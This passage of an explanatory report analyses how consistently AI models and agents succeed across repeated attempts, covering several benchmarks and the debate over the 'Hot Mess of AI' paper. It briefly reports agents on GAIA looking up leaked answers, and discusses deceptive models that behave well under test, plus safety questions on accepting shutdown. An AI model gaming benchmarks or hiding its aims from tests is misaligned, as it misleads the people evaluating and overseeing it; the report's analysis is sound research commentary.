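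The main score, family pass^4, counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four of its prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives this count and adds that the researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code. An easier score, family pass@4, measures whether a model can solve a family at least once.

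Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading companies' most capable models and their faster ones. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on single attempts and scored 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Their family pass^4 scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the same measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

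The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 percentage points for Astra to 80.1 points for the least consistent model. In a comparison of 12 frontier and faster models, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. A buyer who needed only one success would find them almost equally good, although some were far less consistent than others.

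Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third overall for consistency, ahead of the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 80.5%. These results can't isolate the effect of scale, because the companies don't publish the models' sizes.

### How much of the gap the mean predicts

The success rate falls from about 97% on single attempts to 85.8% on family pass^4. Whether this fall shows a serious lack of consistency depends on how many answers have to be right. The table shows how often a model would get every answer right if its errors were independent and all prompts were equally hard.

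| Success on single attempts | Four successes in a row | Sixteen successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 72.4% |

Family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers, and the top five models are much more consistent on it than a 97% mean predicts. They average 85.8%, which a model with a 97% mean and independent errors would achieve over about five attempts. If the metric required only four correct answers, the same average would make them slightly less consistent than predicted. Astra's mean of 97.8% would give 70% over 16 independent attempts, but it scored 92.4%. Even Fable 5.2's 73.7% would require a mean of 98.1% if its errors were independent, and no model had a mean that high.

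The errors must therefore cluster on certain prompts or families, as the failures in the satellite-image test did. For these leading models, the gap comes more from the difficulty of getting 16 answers right in a row than from any unusual tendency to change answers.

By the same arithmetic, a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 18.6%, as the weakest model did. Errors tend to cluster, so the weakest model's mean was probably below 90%. Going from the weakest model to Astra, with its mean of 97.8%, cuts the single-attempt failure rate by a factor of four or five, or somewhat more, and raises family pass^4 fivefold.

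Family pass^4 also mixes run-to-run variation with differences between the four prompts. Suppose a model always failed 3% of the prompts, each in a different family, and always passed the rest. It would fail 12% of the families and score 88%, close to the top five's average, even though its answer to each prompt never changed. A low score can mean that a model answers the same prompt differently when it is repeated, that it consistently fails one variant, or both. Either is a problem for a user who will face many versions of a request.

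### Selected prompts and visual errors

The exam overstates how often models fail easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose its original questions partly because AI models found them hard. They gave each candidate question to five older models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This may have given OpenAI's newer models a small advantage, since the selection used twice as many answers from each of the other two companies' models.

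Questions also had to be easy to explain and solvable with common sense, and a failure had to seem absurd. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below the top five models' single-attempt scores. This doesn't show that the models are more consistent than people, because no person answered the same question repeatedly.

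Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) included a picture, but errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The failure rate on prompts with pictures was therefore at least about twice that on text-only prompts. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. The overall scores are thus a poor guide to how consistently a model handles text-only prompts.

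With only 136 families, the ranking of close competitors is uncertain too. Astra's 92.4% has a margin of error of roughly four or five points, so a model a few points behind might be just as consistent.

Kelly and colleagues also examined whether longer reasoning before an answer would close the gap. It helped far more on text and symbolic tasks than on visual ones, plausibly because a model can recheck a calculation by repeating it, but further reasoning may not correct an object it misread in a picture. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, notes that scores, and possibly rankings, shift with the amount of computing a model uses per answer. A company that shortened its model's reasoning to save money could therefore make the model less consistent without changing its parameters.

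## Whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model that answers a single question. It may search the web, run code and change a database. It chooses each action based on earlier results, so a small difference near the start of a run can change the rest of the run.

In 2024 Shunyu Yao and colleagues measured this effect with τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from customers of a fictional airline or online shop. A language model plays the customer, and the agent passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. They also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. Their best agent, which used GPT-4o, completed more than 60% of the shop tasks on single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A beta distribution with a + b = 1, in which half the variance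 lies within tasks, would give a pass^8 of about 29% at a mean of 60%, so the agent was slightly less consistent than under this simple model.

### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether agents have become more consistent since then. The final version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It uses two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The second consists of 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

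In the study, agents attempted every task five times. GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways to resemble messages from hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further runs, a fifth of tool calls were made to fail, or the data arrived in a different format. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer.

Two of the study's measures bear directly on consistency:

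outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on original requests, up to a maximum of 1

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that is right on 80% of the original requests and 72% of the reworded ones has a prompt robustness of 0.9. Because this measure compares two averages, it misses changes that cancel out. One agent on GAIA had a perfect prompt robustness of 1.00, although it was right only 34.4% of the time and had one of the lowest outcome-consistency scores, 0.58.

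Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over the two years, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton, the models added in the latest update were all noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Some measures changed more than others. The table compares the dashboard's least accurate agent with its most accurate one, using figures averaged over the two benchmarks. The last column shows how much closer the more accurate agent is to a perfect score.

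| Measure | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Reduction in distance from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 4.2-fold |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 2.1-fold |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 | 3.2-fold |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 | More than 20-fold |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.7-fold |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.3-fold |
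| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 | None |

Calibration measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate: an agent that claims 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether its confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The most accurate agent's stated confidence was much closer to its overall success rate, but it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

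Agents also varied from one run to the next in how they reached their results. They tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order. Across the 15 agents, similarity between runs ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for their order.

### Why constant failure counts as consistency

Outcome consistency improved so little partly because of how it is calculated. With five attempts, a task scores 1 if the agent always fails, 0.36 after one success, 0.04 after two or three, 0.36 after four and 1 after five. As an agent gradually learns a task, its score therefore falls before it rises again.

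Suppose an agent fails all ten tasks on every attempt. Its outcome consistency is a perfect 1. A second agent always solves three of the tasks, never solves another three, and solves each of the remaining four in three attempts out of five. Its outcome consistency is only 0.62, although it does better than the first agent on seven tasks and equally badly on the other three.

This effect is visible on GAIA. In *Benchmark*, Princeton University's dashboard page for GAIA, the least accurate agent was right 12.9% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.84. Agents that were right 68.5%, 73.3% and 79.2% of the time also scored 0.84 for consistency.

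Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures independent of accuracy, but their original formula gave every task with mixed results the same score. With five runs, that score was −0.25, which the software replaced with zero. The measure therefore equalled the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

After four outside readers pointed out the mistake, Princeton switched to the current formula, which restores a smooth scale from 0 to 1 but doesn't remove the effect of accuracy.

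Dividing the within-task variance by the total variance, m(1 − m), where m is the agent's accuracy, does remove it. The table below groups the 15 agents by GAIA accuracy and shows averages calculated from their published scores.

| Accuracy on GAIA | Agents | Failure rate | Outcome consistency | Variance within tasks | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–34% | 7 | 72% | 0.71 | 0.073 | 37% |
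| 47–63% | 4 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.074 | 30% |
| 68–79% | 4 | 26% | 0.84 | 0.041 | 22% |

From the lowest to the middle group, failures fell by more than a third but variance hardly changed, as expected when success rates move towards 50%. From the middle to the highest group, failures and variance both fell by a factor of about 1.8. The share of variance within tasks fell at both steps, so the more accurate agents were generally more consistent than their accuracy alone would predict.

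This is more encouraging than the study's headline finding, but the groups are small and agents of similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Princeton University's dashboard page for GPT-5.5, *Agent*, reports an accuracy of 62.8% on GAIA. The model's outcome consistency there was only 0.60, lower than that of 12 of the other 14 agents. The shares in the table are also somewhat too low, because a few runs per task don't reveal all the variation.

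The τ-bench results depend on even fewer tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. These figures are consistent with three runs per task, not five, and with GPT-5.5 passing some runs and failing others on five of the 26 tasks. If so, it passed 18 or 19 tasks every time, and one more task with mixed results would have lowered its outcome consistency by about 0.03. Some of the mixed results may have come from the simulated customer, who can respond differently in each run.

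### Differences in how the models ran

The comparison over time may be unfair to newer models. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but reasoning models don't offer this setting and ran with their makers' defaults. The four oldest models ran at temperature zero, while six of the later ones were reasoning models. Some of the newer models' inconsistency could therefore come from random sampling that the older models didn't have.

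On GAIA, agents could also find the answers without solving the tasks. Princeton researchers found that one file available to the agents contained the correct answers, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that some agents went straight to websites hosting the answers. They fixed all three problems. An agent that looks up answers can be both accurate and consistent, so any results from before these fixes may overstate both.

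### What the overall score includes

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, strongly recommended accepting an earlier, 14-model version of the study. The reviewer's main criticism was that the study gives its measures equal weight, although a bank may care far more about broken rules than about unpredictable computing costs. If some measures rise and fall together, the overall score may also count the same property more than once. The reviewer also questioned the use of agents' own reports of their confidence and of a language model's judgement of how harmful an error was. Neither benchmark represents high-stakes fields such as medicine or law.

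The overall score is also a poor guide to whether agents repeat their successes, because it gives outcome consistency little weight. The dashboard's figures fit a simple average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the overall score.

Predictability is based on the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so a third of the overall score is closely tied to accuracy. Another third is robustness, which had little room to improve because most agents already scored close to the maximum for handling failed tools and altered formats.

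Rabanser and colleagues also argue that two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. They are responding to the objection that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They accept this only for a perfect agent, just as a classifier with no errors can't make more errors about one group of people than another.

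The GAIA figures support this reply for agents of middling accuracy. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60, while an agent only six points more accurate scored 0.84. The objection looks stronger among the best agents. On the average of the two benchmarks, the four most accurate agents also have the four highest outcome-consistency scores, from 0.81 to 0.87.

### Repeated runs on a desktop computer

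An agent can also be inconsistent because the task is unclear or its environment changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues separated these causes in experiments on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks.

Among the six agents tested, the more accurate ones were better at repeating a success. Dividing pass^3 by the mean score gives the chance that, after one success, the next two attempts at the same task also succeed. This chance was 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate agent, and 55% for OpenCUA, the least accurate. Much of the difference reflects Claude's higher success rate.

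Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. For three agents, they removed random sampling by setting the temperature to zero and using software that gives the same result for every batch size. For the other three, they made cosmetic changes to the desktop. They also gave those three clearer instructions, written by consulting the programs that mark the tasks.

| Change | Agent | pass^3 before | pass^3 after |
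|---|---|---|---|
| No random sampling | Qwen-3VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| No random sampling | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| No random sampling | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| Cosmetic changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Cosmetic changes | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
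| Clearer instructions | Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Removing random sampling helped two agents and hurt one, but none of the three became fully consistent. Without sampling, the Qwen agent succeeded on 29.3% of single attempts but succeeded on all three attempts for only 16.6% of tasks. A model that always responds the same way to the same screen can still take a different path if a window opens a moment later.

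Clearer instructions helped all three agents that received them, and GPT-5 gained the most. Some of GPT-5's earlier inconsistency arose because a request could reasonably mean several things and the marking program accepted only one of them. A benchmark with vague tasks can therefore make agents look less consistent than they would be with precise requests. But people also make vague requests, so this kind of inconsistency will affect users too.

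The cosmetic changes lowered Claude's pass^3 by more than chance would explain, but the declines for GPT-5 and Kimi could be due to chance. Claude started out the most consistent, so its score had the most room to fall. Claude's result suggests that repeating a task under identical conditions somewhat overstates how reliably an agent will perform on another person's computer.

### ShellBench and the newest models

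The newest models still give mixed results on many everyday tasks. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. Each model was run in up to five harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it, for a total of 53,100 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 62.5%.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that Astra completed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% on all three, so its results were mixed on 26.3%. If p is the chance of success on one attempt at a task, the chance of a mixed result in three attempts is 3p(1 − p). Dividing 26.3% by three therefore gives an average variance within tasks of 0.088, about 37% of the total variance.

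GPT-5, a much older model, had a similar profile on OSWorld, where about 33% of its variance was within tasks. Agents may still have improved since then, because GPT-5 might do much worse on ShellBench's tasks. Researchers replace benchmarks when models start to master them, and the new ones often bring success rates back towards 50%, where results vary most. Someone who compares only each year's latest benchmark results could therefore conclude that agents never become more consistent, even if they become very consistent on any fixed set of tasks.

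Strict marking also affects ShellBench's results, because on 90 of its tasks an answer must meet every required criterion to pass. The typical task comes with a short request and about 190 files, some of which are out of date or contradict one another. In one task, agents had to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. They picked the right one in 522 of 531 runs, but only 152 runs passed. In 331 runs, the only fault was that the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. An agent that always picks the right restaurant but only sometimes names its sources will look inconsistent under this rule, although a user who only wants a recommendation might not notice the difference.

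Koc also warns that some of the variation may come from the judge, which marked each run only once. If the judge sometimes marks equally good answers differently, Astra is more consistent than measured.

Ewington-Pitsos found that the harness made little difference to the average, which ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. This slightly reduces the concern that the Princeton study used only one harness for each benchmark, but harnesses with similar averages could still differ in how consistently they complete each task.

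### Release dates and model size

Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. It attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. This is plausible, but weaker models could also score well on consistency because they fail the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues themselves suggest that consistent failure may explain why some models had more consistent results on GAIA's hardest questions than on its easier ones.

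The study also doesn't measure size directly, but groups models as efficient, frontier or reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest model in the study, counts as efficient, while GPT-4 Turbo, which came out two years earlier, counts as frontier. Comparisons between these categories therefore mix the effects of size with those of age and training methods.

Comparing agents by release date also can't isolate the effect of scale, because developers changed other things at the same time, and an improvement from one change could have hidden a decline from another. The comparison can still show whether the agents available to customers became more consistent over time. Cases such as GPT-5.5 on GAIA show that a newer and more accurate model isn't necessarily more consistent.

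The study comes closest to a controlled comparison with GPT-5.2, which it tests both with and without extended reasoning. The two versions have the same release date and differ in the amount of reasoning, not in model size. Rabanser and colleagues take their results as a sign that scale alone won't make agents reliable, but they also call for studies that control for model size, training data and harness design.

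## Whether the errors of larger models are more random or more systematic

The Princeton measures record how often an agent's results change between runs, but not whether its failures are alike. Two models may fail equally often, with one repeating the same mistake and the other making a different one each time. A user who asks the same question again can notice the varying mistakes because the answers disagree, but can't distinguish a repeated mistake from a reliable answer this way.

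### One question, ten answers

Suppose two models each answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, choosing from four cities. Neither ever picks Canberra, the right answer.

| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 33% |

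To calculate the last four columns, we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen city and a 0 for the others. Canberra is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Sydney is (0, 1, 0, 0). An answer's error is the sum of its squared differences from the right answer, which is 2 for any wrong city.

Model D's average answer is (0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Its squared bias is the squared distance from that average to the right answer, 1² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 1.34. Its variance is the average squared distance from its individual answers to their own average, 0.66. The two parts always add up to the average error:

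error = squared bias + variance.

Bias here means a consistent departure from the right answer, not prejudice. All of C's error is bias. D's error includes some variance but is still mostly bias, because D's average answer is far from Canberra.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this decomposition to language models. Their main quantity is error incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, it is

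error incoherence = sum of the variances ÷ sum of the errors.

Error incoherence is 0 when a model never changes its answers, and it approaches 1 when its answers are right on average and wrong only by chance. If error incoherence rises as models grow, variance is shrinking more slowly than total error, and if it falls, variance is shrinking faster.

### Why the share can rise as a model improves

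Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model's squared bias on a question with success rate p is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is p. If the success rate rises from 50% to 90%, incoherence therefore also rises from 50% to 90%, even though both squared bias and variance shrink.

Right-or-wrong scoring can't distinguish C from D, because both have a success rate of zero. The squared measure in the table can, because it records which wrong city a model picked. For a model that names one option each time, it gives

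error incoherence = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + s)/2,

where s is the chance that two of the model's wrong answers are the same. C has an s of 1 and D has an s of 0.34. When s is 1, the formula reduces to p. When the wrong answers are scattered, incoherence is higher than p, but it still rises with p as long as s stays the same. It could fall if a better model's remaining mistakes all settled on one tempting option.

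For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a third measure, which compares logarithms of probabilities. If a model names one option each time, their definition gives approximately

error incoherence = (1 − share of the most common answer) ÷ (1 − share of the right answer).

Once the right answer is the most common one, the two shares are equal, and the measure counts all remaining error on that question as variance. The table shows how the three measures change on a question with four options.

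| Success rate | Right-or-wrong scoring | Squared measure, wrong answers spread evenly | Logarithmic measure, one repeated wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 47% | 25% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | About 100% |

The mechanical link therefore also holds for the multiple-choice measures, and it is stronger for the logarithmic measure. For the paper's programming test, the link is exact for each individual check, because a check scores only 1 or 0.

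Across many questions, the link is much weaker. Suppose a small model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on each of eight questions and a 20% chance on each of two others. Under right-or-wrong scoring, its incoherence is 50%. A larger model always solves the eight but does no better on the other two. Its mean score rises from 68% to 84%, but its incoherence falls to 20%, because its remaining error comes from two questions that it usually gets wrong. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether incoherence rises or falls with size.

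The answer also depends on what the variance is compared with. In the Princeton results on GAIA, variance within tasks made up 37% of the total variance for the least accurate group of agents and 22% for the most accurate group. Dividing the within-task variance by the failure rate instead gives an incoherence of about 10% for the least accurate group and 16% for the most accurate. The more accurate agents were more consistent than their accuracy alone would predict, but a larger share of their error was random.

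### How the experiments worked

The idea behind the paper comes from an essay by one of its researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), which proposed that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The essay also reported that a small group of scientists ranked animals, organisations and AI models in line with this idea. Hägele and colleagues set out to replace these opinions with measurements.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so the models are now well behind the frontier. The tests included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. On SWE-bench, the models tried to fix bugs in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests each fix passed. They also asked the models about safety-related behaviour, such as whether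 the models would accept being switched off.

Statisticians traditionally estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and collected at least 30 answers to every question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each set. The variance on these two tests therefore combines run-to-run variation with the effect of changing the examples.

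For the main results on GPQA, the Claude and OpenAI models assigned a probability to every option instead of picking one. A model that rates two options as equally likely might alternate between them if it has to pick one, which produces variance. With probabilities, it can assign 50% to each every time, so the same uncertainty produces no variance.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

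Hägele and colleagues divided the questions into equal groups by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. This pattern held for science questions and most of the safety questions, and incoherence was also higher in software repairs that took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose for its unusually high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer on almost every attempt.

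Models also did worse on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so part of this pattern reflects difficulty. But lower accuracy alone would tend to reduce incoherence, because on a single question incoherence tends to fall as the success rate falls. A likely explanation is that the hard groups contain many questions that a model answers inconsistently, while most of the error in the easy groups comes from a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

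To separate the effect of reasoning length from that of question difficulty, the researchers split each model's attempts at each GPQA question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Software repairs with more actions than usual showed the same difference.

Another critic of the paper argues that this comparison still doesn't establish the cause. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the question, even if reasoning for longer didn't make the model more erratic.

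Another result in the paper strengthens this objection. When Hägele and colleagues raised the limit on how long models could reason, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made answers vary more, raising the limit should have increased incoherence. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that a model is having difficulty on that attempt.

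### What changed with model size

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, which share one design and all reason before they answer. They divided the MMLU questions into equal-sized groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy rose with model size in every group, and rose fastest on the hardest questions.

Squared bias fell with model size at a similar rate in all the groups. Variance fell steeply on the easiest questions, but on the hardest it fell much more slowly, and more slowly than squared bias. Larger models' errors were therefore less incoherent on easy questions, while on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose. Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They found a similar pattern on GPQA. On both tests, the length of the Qwen3 models' reasoning predicted incoherence better than their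 size did.

The mechanical link may explain much of this. On a hard question, a small model often fails every time, while a larger one may succeed on some attempts, which makes a systematic error partly random. On easy questions, a larger model already succeeds nearly every time, so its few remaining errors are more likely to be consistent. Some of them may be mistakes in the answer key, which cause a good model's correct answers to be marked wrong on every attempt.

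Two other model families gave mixed support. On the hardest group of MMLU questions, incoherence rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 but not in Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size in both.

The clearest result came from tiny models on an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. The models learned to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each model then started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, producing every step itself.

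The researchers compared where the models finished against the true lowest point. Bias measures how far the average finishing point was from the lowest point, and variance measures how widely the finishing points were scattered. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so the larger models' errors were more incoherent, meaning that variance made up a larger share of them. The smaller models lost the correct path sooner and then stalled, which limited how far their finishing points could scatter.

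This experiment controls size far better than a comparison between commercial models, but it measures a different kind of variation. The models ran at temperature zero, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem. The largest model in the experiment had thousands of times fewer parameters than the largest Qwen3 model.

### The dispute over what incoherence means

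The word "incoherence" drew the most criticism. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) argues that the paper switches between its technical definition and the ordinary meaning, in which an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective. Under the technical definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is at least 99.9% incoherent, even though it is rarely wrong. The same definition counts a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent.

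Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but not the conclusion about the accurate one. He replies that if the accurate model's few failures were nearly all due to variance, any unwanted goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and from moment to moment. That would make it safer for people than a model whose copies all pursued the same wrong goal. He makes an exception for a model whose developers had trained it towards a harmful goal.

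RobertM also objects that the paper leaves out deceptive models, which would behave well until they had a chance to pursue other aims. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such deception is a clear case of bias, because the model would consistently reach an outcome that people did not want. Deception does fit that definition of bias, but a test could detect it only if the model pursued its other aims during the test, so low measured bias would not rule it out.

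The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings", but RobertM points out that incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group. RobertM does not make the same criticism of the results on task length.

Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison show a robust increase in incoherence, but those two are the survey of scientists' opinions and the tiny models. The third setting, the only one that measures the errors of real language models of different sizes, gave mixed results. The evidence supports his more modest statement, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, much better than it supports a general increase.

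RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about how far the results for the tiny models extend. RobertM argues that a small model that misses the target because it lacks ability is not misaligned in the sense that worries safety researchers, so its bias doesn't show what a superintelligent system would want. Sohl-Dickstein responds that patterns in the errors of small models have often held for much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. Total loss has indeed followed smooth trends over a wide range of model sizes. It is less certain that the division of loss into bias and variance does too, since that division already depends on how hard the questions are.

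RobertM adds that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can pursue difficult goals over long periods, which should make those systems more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein replies that this work reduces the total number of errors and isn't aimed at changing the mix of random and systematic ones. His distinction is valid but hard to maintain in practice, because a company that trains an agent to finish long tasks will reward it for avoiding both kinds.

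In response to the criticism, Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said the team had written too hastily. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues state that both bias and variance drop as models grow, and that the relationship between intelligence and incoherence is inconsistent. They also replaced "incoherence" with "error incoherence", and the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the new term.

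The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that a single figure for incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The measure also requires a known right answer, which some tasks lack. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose at random, so variation between attempts need not be an error.

### Which part shrinks more slowly

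Experiments by other researchers also give mixed results. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put short science and trivia questions to Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. For each question, they compared the model's most likely answer with 15 randomly sampled answers. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples agreed with it in meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

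Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so the larger models' errors on these short questions were more systematic. This agrees with the Qwen3 results on easy questions and shows that errors do not always become more random with scale.

The strict definition may account for some of the pattern. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, all 15 samples will give that answer in 46% of cases. If a larger model gives it 99% of the time, the figure is 86%. Some mistakes could therefore move from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent one without becoming more common.

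Self-consistent errors are also harder to catch. Tan and colleagues tested a detector that looks for disagreement between a model's sampled answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the science questions, the detector scored 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A second model can help catch self-consistent errors, because these often differ between models. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model consistently gave a wrong answer to a question, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

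Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found the opposite trend in longer answers, using another kind of variance. He compared the probabilities that smaller Qwen3 models gave to possible next tokens with those from the 32-billion-parameter model. Bias was the average gap between the two sets of probabilities, and variance was how much the gap differed from one possible token to another. Both shrank as the models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but variance's share of the squared error rose from 31% to 49%, so squared bias must have shrunk by about twice as large a factor as variance. This variance is measured across the options at a single step, so it doesn't show how much a model's complete answers would differ if someone asked the same question again.

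In Chakrabarti's results on one test of long factual answers, the smallest model's share of false claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, while the largest model's rose from 11% to about 28%. He estimates these relative increases at 14% and 153%, and his title, which suggests that larger models are less reliable, rests on that comparison. The largest model did get worse faster within an answer, but it finished with a much lower error rate than the smallest model had at the start.

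Error incoherence needs the same care, because variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the variance itself shrinks. Suppose that each tenfold increase in parameters divides a model's squared bias by four and its variance by two. The starting values below are invented.

| Parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.3000 | 0.1000 | 0.4000 | 25% |
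| 10 times | 0.0750 | 0.0500 | 0.1250 | 40% |
| 100 times | 0.0188 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 0.0047 | 0.0125 | 0.0172 | 73% |

Across the table, variance falls eightfold and total error falls 23-fold. The largest of the four models has the lowest variance, but its errors are the most incoherent because variance makes up a larger share of its total error.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, variance seems to have fallen more slowly than both squared bias and total error only on the hardest questions. On easy multiple-choice questions, variance fell faster than squared bias, and the results on short factual questions point the same way. The finding on hard questions is tentative because the trend was noisy and one of the three model families did not show it on MMLU. If it holds, larger models will give fewer erratic answers to any fixed set of questions, but their answers to the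 hardest questions will be the last to become consistent.

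## How long a task AI can complete at 50%, 80% and 99% reliability

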